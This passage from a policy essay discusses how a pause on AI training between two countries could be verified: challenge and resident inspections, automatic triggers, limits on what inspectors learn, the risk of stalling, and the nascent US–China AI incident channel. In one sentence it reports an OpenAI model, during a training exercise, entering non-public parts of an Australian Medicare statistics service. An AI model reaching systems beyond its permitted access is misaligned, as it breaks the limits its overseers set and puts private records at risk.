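Daley describes a milder agreement, in which the two countries may continue large training runs but must declare them in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask for access when they did not match. Daley wants a rapid challenge process, because a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The consequences would be graduated and could include tighter inspection or a suspension of market access.

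Graduated consequences follow from the cost-ratio rule, since a milder measure requires less certainty. Suppose suspending trade would leave A worse off by 0.05 if B was innocent and better off by 0.2 if B was guilty (both figures are invented). A should suspend trade once it was 20% sure that B was guilty, and a middle alarm alone would make it 21% sure. It could then wait for a failed inspection before considering anything harder to undo.

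Someone still has to request the inspection, and governments have been reluctant to do so. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states tend not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

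An automatic trigger would set off many inspections of innocent sites. If there are 335 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, the lower estimate given earlier, a false alarm rate of 5% per site each quarter would mean about 17 unnecessary inspections a quarter. That seems manageable, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Staffing may be harder, since they put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

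Their proposal came out of a two-day research event at which they analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. The researchers argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. For a pause between two countries, these precedents point towards mutual inspection, which also gives each side a stake in what the other's inspectors report. Contrition needs a shared record of fault, and a joint team would suit that better than two national teams.

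### Inspectors who are already inside

A and B could save most of the 18 days by posting inspectors permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked what left through the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

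AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. The article argues that this requires no new technology, because the companies already log most of this information for their own use. Plan A's inspectors, too, would already be in place when an alarm came.

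If A's analysts grew suspicious of a sudden jump in B's capabilities, an inspector in B's laboratory could look up the training records the same afternoon. Such checks would be most useful for signals with many innocent explanations, such as capability jumps and odd power readings. They would do little to uncover a secret site. The article relies on chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find such sites, but these leave the gaps described earlier.

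### Secrets, delay and excuses

A second test is useful only if B agrees to it, and B has reasons to refuse even when it has complied. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that arms control is so rare because inspections can expose military weaknesses. This danger is greatest where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Unlike a missile silo, a single cluster of AI chips can serve a chatbot, a spy agency and an air force. Inspectors checking a training limit could learn how fast B can mobilise its computing power and which sites matter most to its military.

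AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets are already easy to steal. Employees move between firms, staff share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break in through software. That weakens the case for protecting trade secrets, but Coe and Vaynman's argument is about military vulnerability, and A could not learn which data centre to bomb from a stolen algorithm. Trade secrets may still matter, because if inspections made it easier for a lagging B to pick up A's methods, they would shorten the response window in Gan's model and offset some of the time they were meant to save.

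Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the fact of compliance from all other information, and that B should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture whether this would work against a determined state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a cruder version called managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. This is awkward for AI because the inspectors need to examine the computers.

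Consultation and inspection also take time, and a guilty B could answer every question slowly, offer partial access, and keep training. With the payoffs in the running example, 18 extra days of cheating are worth only about 0.14 to B, and one quarter of racing would still deter it. The serious danger is that B gains a decisive lead or destroys the evidence in those days. The chemical treaty requires the host to start recording, no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, the vehicles that leave a suspected site, but recording vehicles would not detect a trained model sent out over a network.

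A treaty could remove much of the reward for stalling by requiring B to pause the disputed work from the day of the request until the inspectors reported. At the middle setting, an innocent state would lose a few days of computing every five years. The treaty could also treat a missed deadline as a failed inspection. A could prepare to restart training while it waited, as long as B knew about the preparations and did not mistake them for a breach. These measures would not stop work at a second site that A had not found.

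The officials who judge the explanation are another weak point. Those who negotiated the pause will want it to succeed and may accept a poor excuse, so B could rely on their leniency without having to fool the inspectors. Suppose they excused 30% of failed inspections. A would then answer only 40% of violations, and one quarter of racing would no longer be enough to deter B. The punishment would have to reduce B's payoff by about 1.75 rather than 1.5.

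Opponents of an agreement can also use doubt to argue against it. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either number. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

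Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but digging the cavity in secret would have been difficult, and opponents stressed the cases in which it would work. An AI agreement would face the same kind of argument. Someone can always describe a training run spread over a few more sites and demand more access to rule it out. More access makes the other side more worried about spying, so that side shares less, which leaves more doubt for opponents to point to.

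Daley suggests that the two countries test the monitoring methods together before anyone takes a position on a treaty. They would try to beat the monitoring under agreed assumptions, have the results independently replicated, and publish ranges of uncertainty. A panel would handle the sensitive parts, and the plan would work only if both countries trusted it. A minister who wanted to excuse or condemn B would then have to dispute a number both countries had already accepted. Daley cites as a precedent a group of scientists that took two decades to develop methods for verifying a nuclear test ban, but thinks AI would need short cycles of testing that the two countries could revise as they went.

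Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for inspections, which would prevent officials from stopping an inspection by declining to ask for it or starting one with a weak excuse. People would still have to decide what the inspectors' report meant.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to build a system that could become a consultative body for AI, although it covers accidents, not compliance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The system was for incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks did not include chip export controls.

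Later that week the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same thing by the two terms. If one of them later used SI only for the most advanced systems, the two statements would cover different incidents.

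Very little else is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what the other side should do after an alert. The article also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in a training exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, nobody outside the two governments could say whether Washington would have had to alert Beijing.

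The article also reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond. A consultative body exists to correct this kind of misperception.

As Bessent described it, the channel lets a government report a serious incident involving its own models. This would suit a state that has broken a rule by accident and wants to admit it. It would not help if A were alarmed about something B had apparently done, because A would need to question B and B would need some duty to answer. It would also fail whenever the responsible side did not yet know what had happened, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

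The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to go further in the November talks by exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing as a topic.

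When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, which gives Chinese firms another reason to stockpile.

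Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. The Standing Consultative Commission had such a habit because it met on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone had a complaint. The AI dialogue has so far advanced around meetings between the two presidents, and the next is due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
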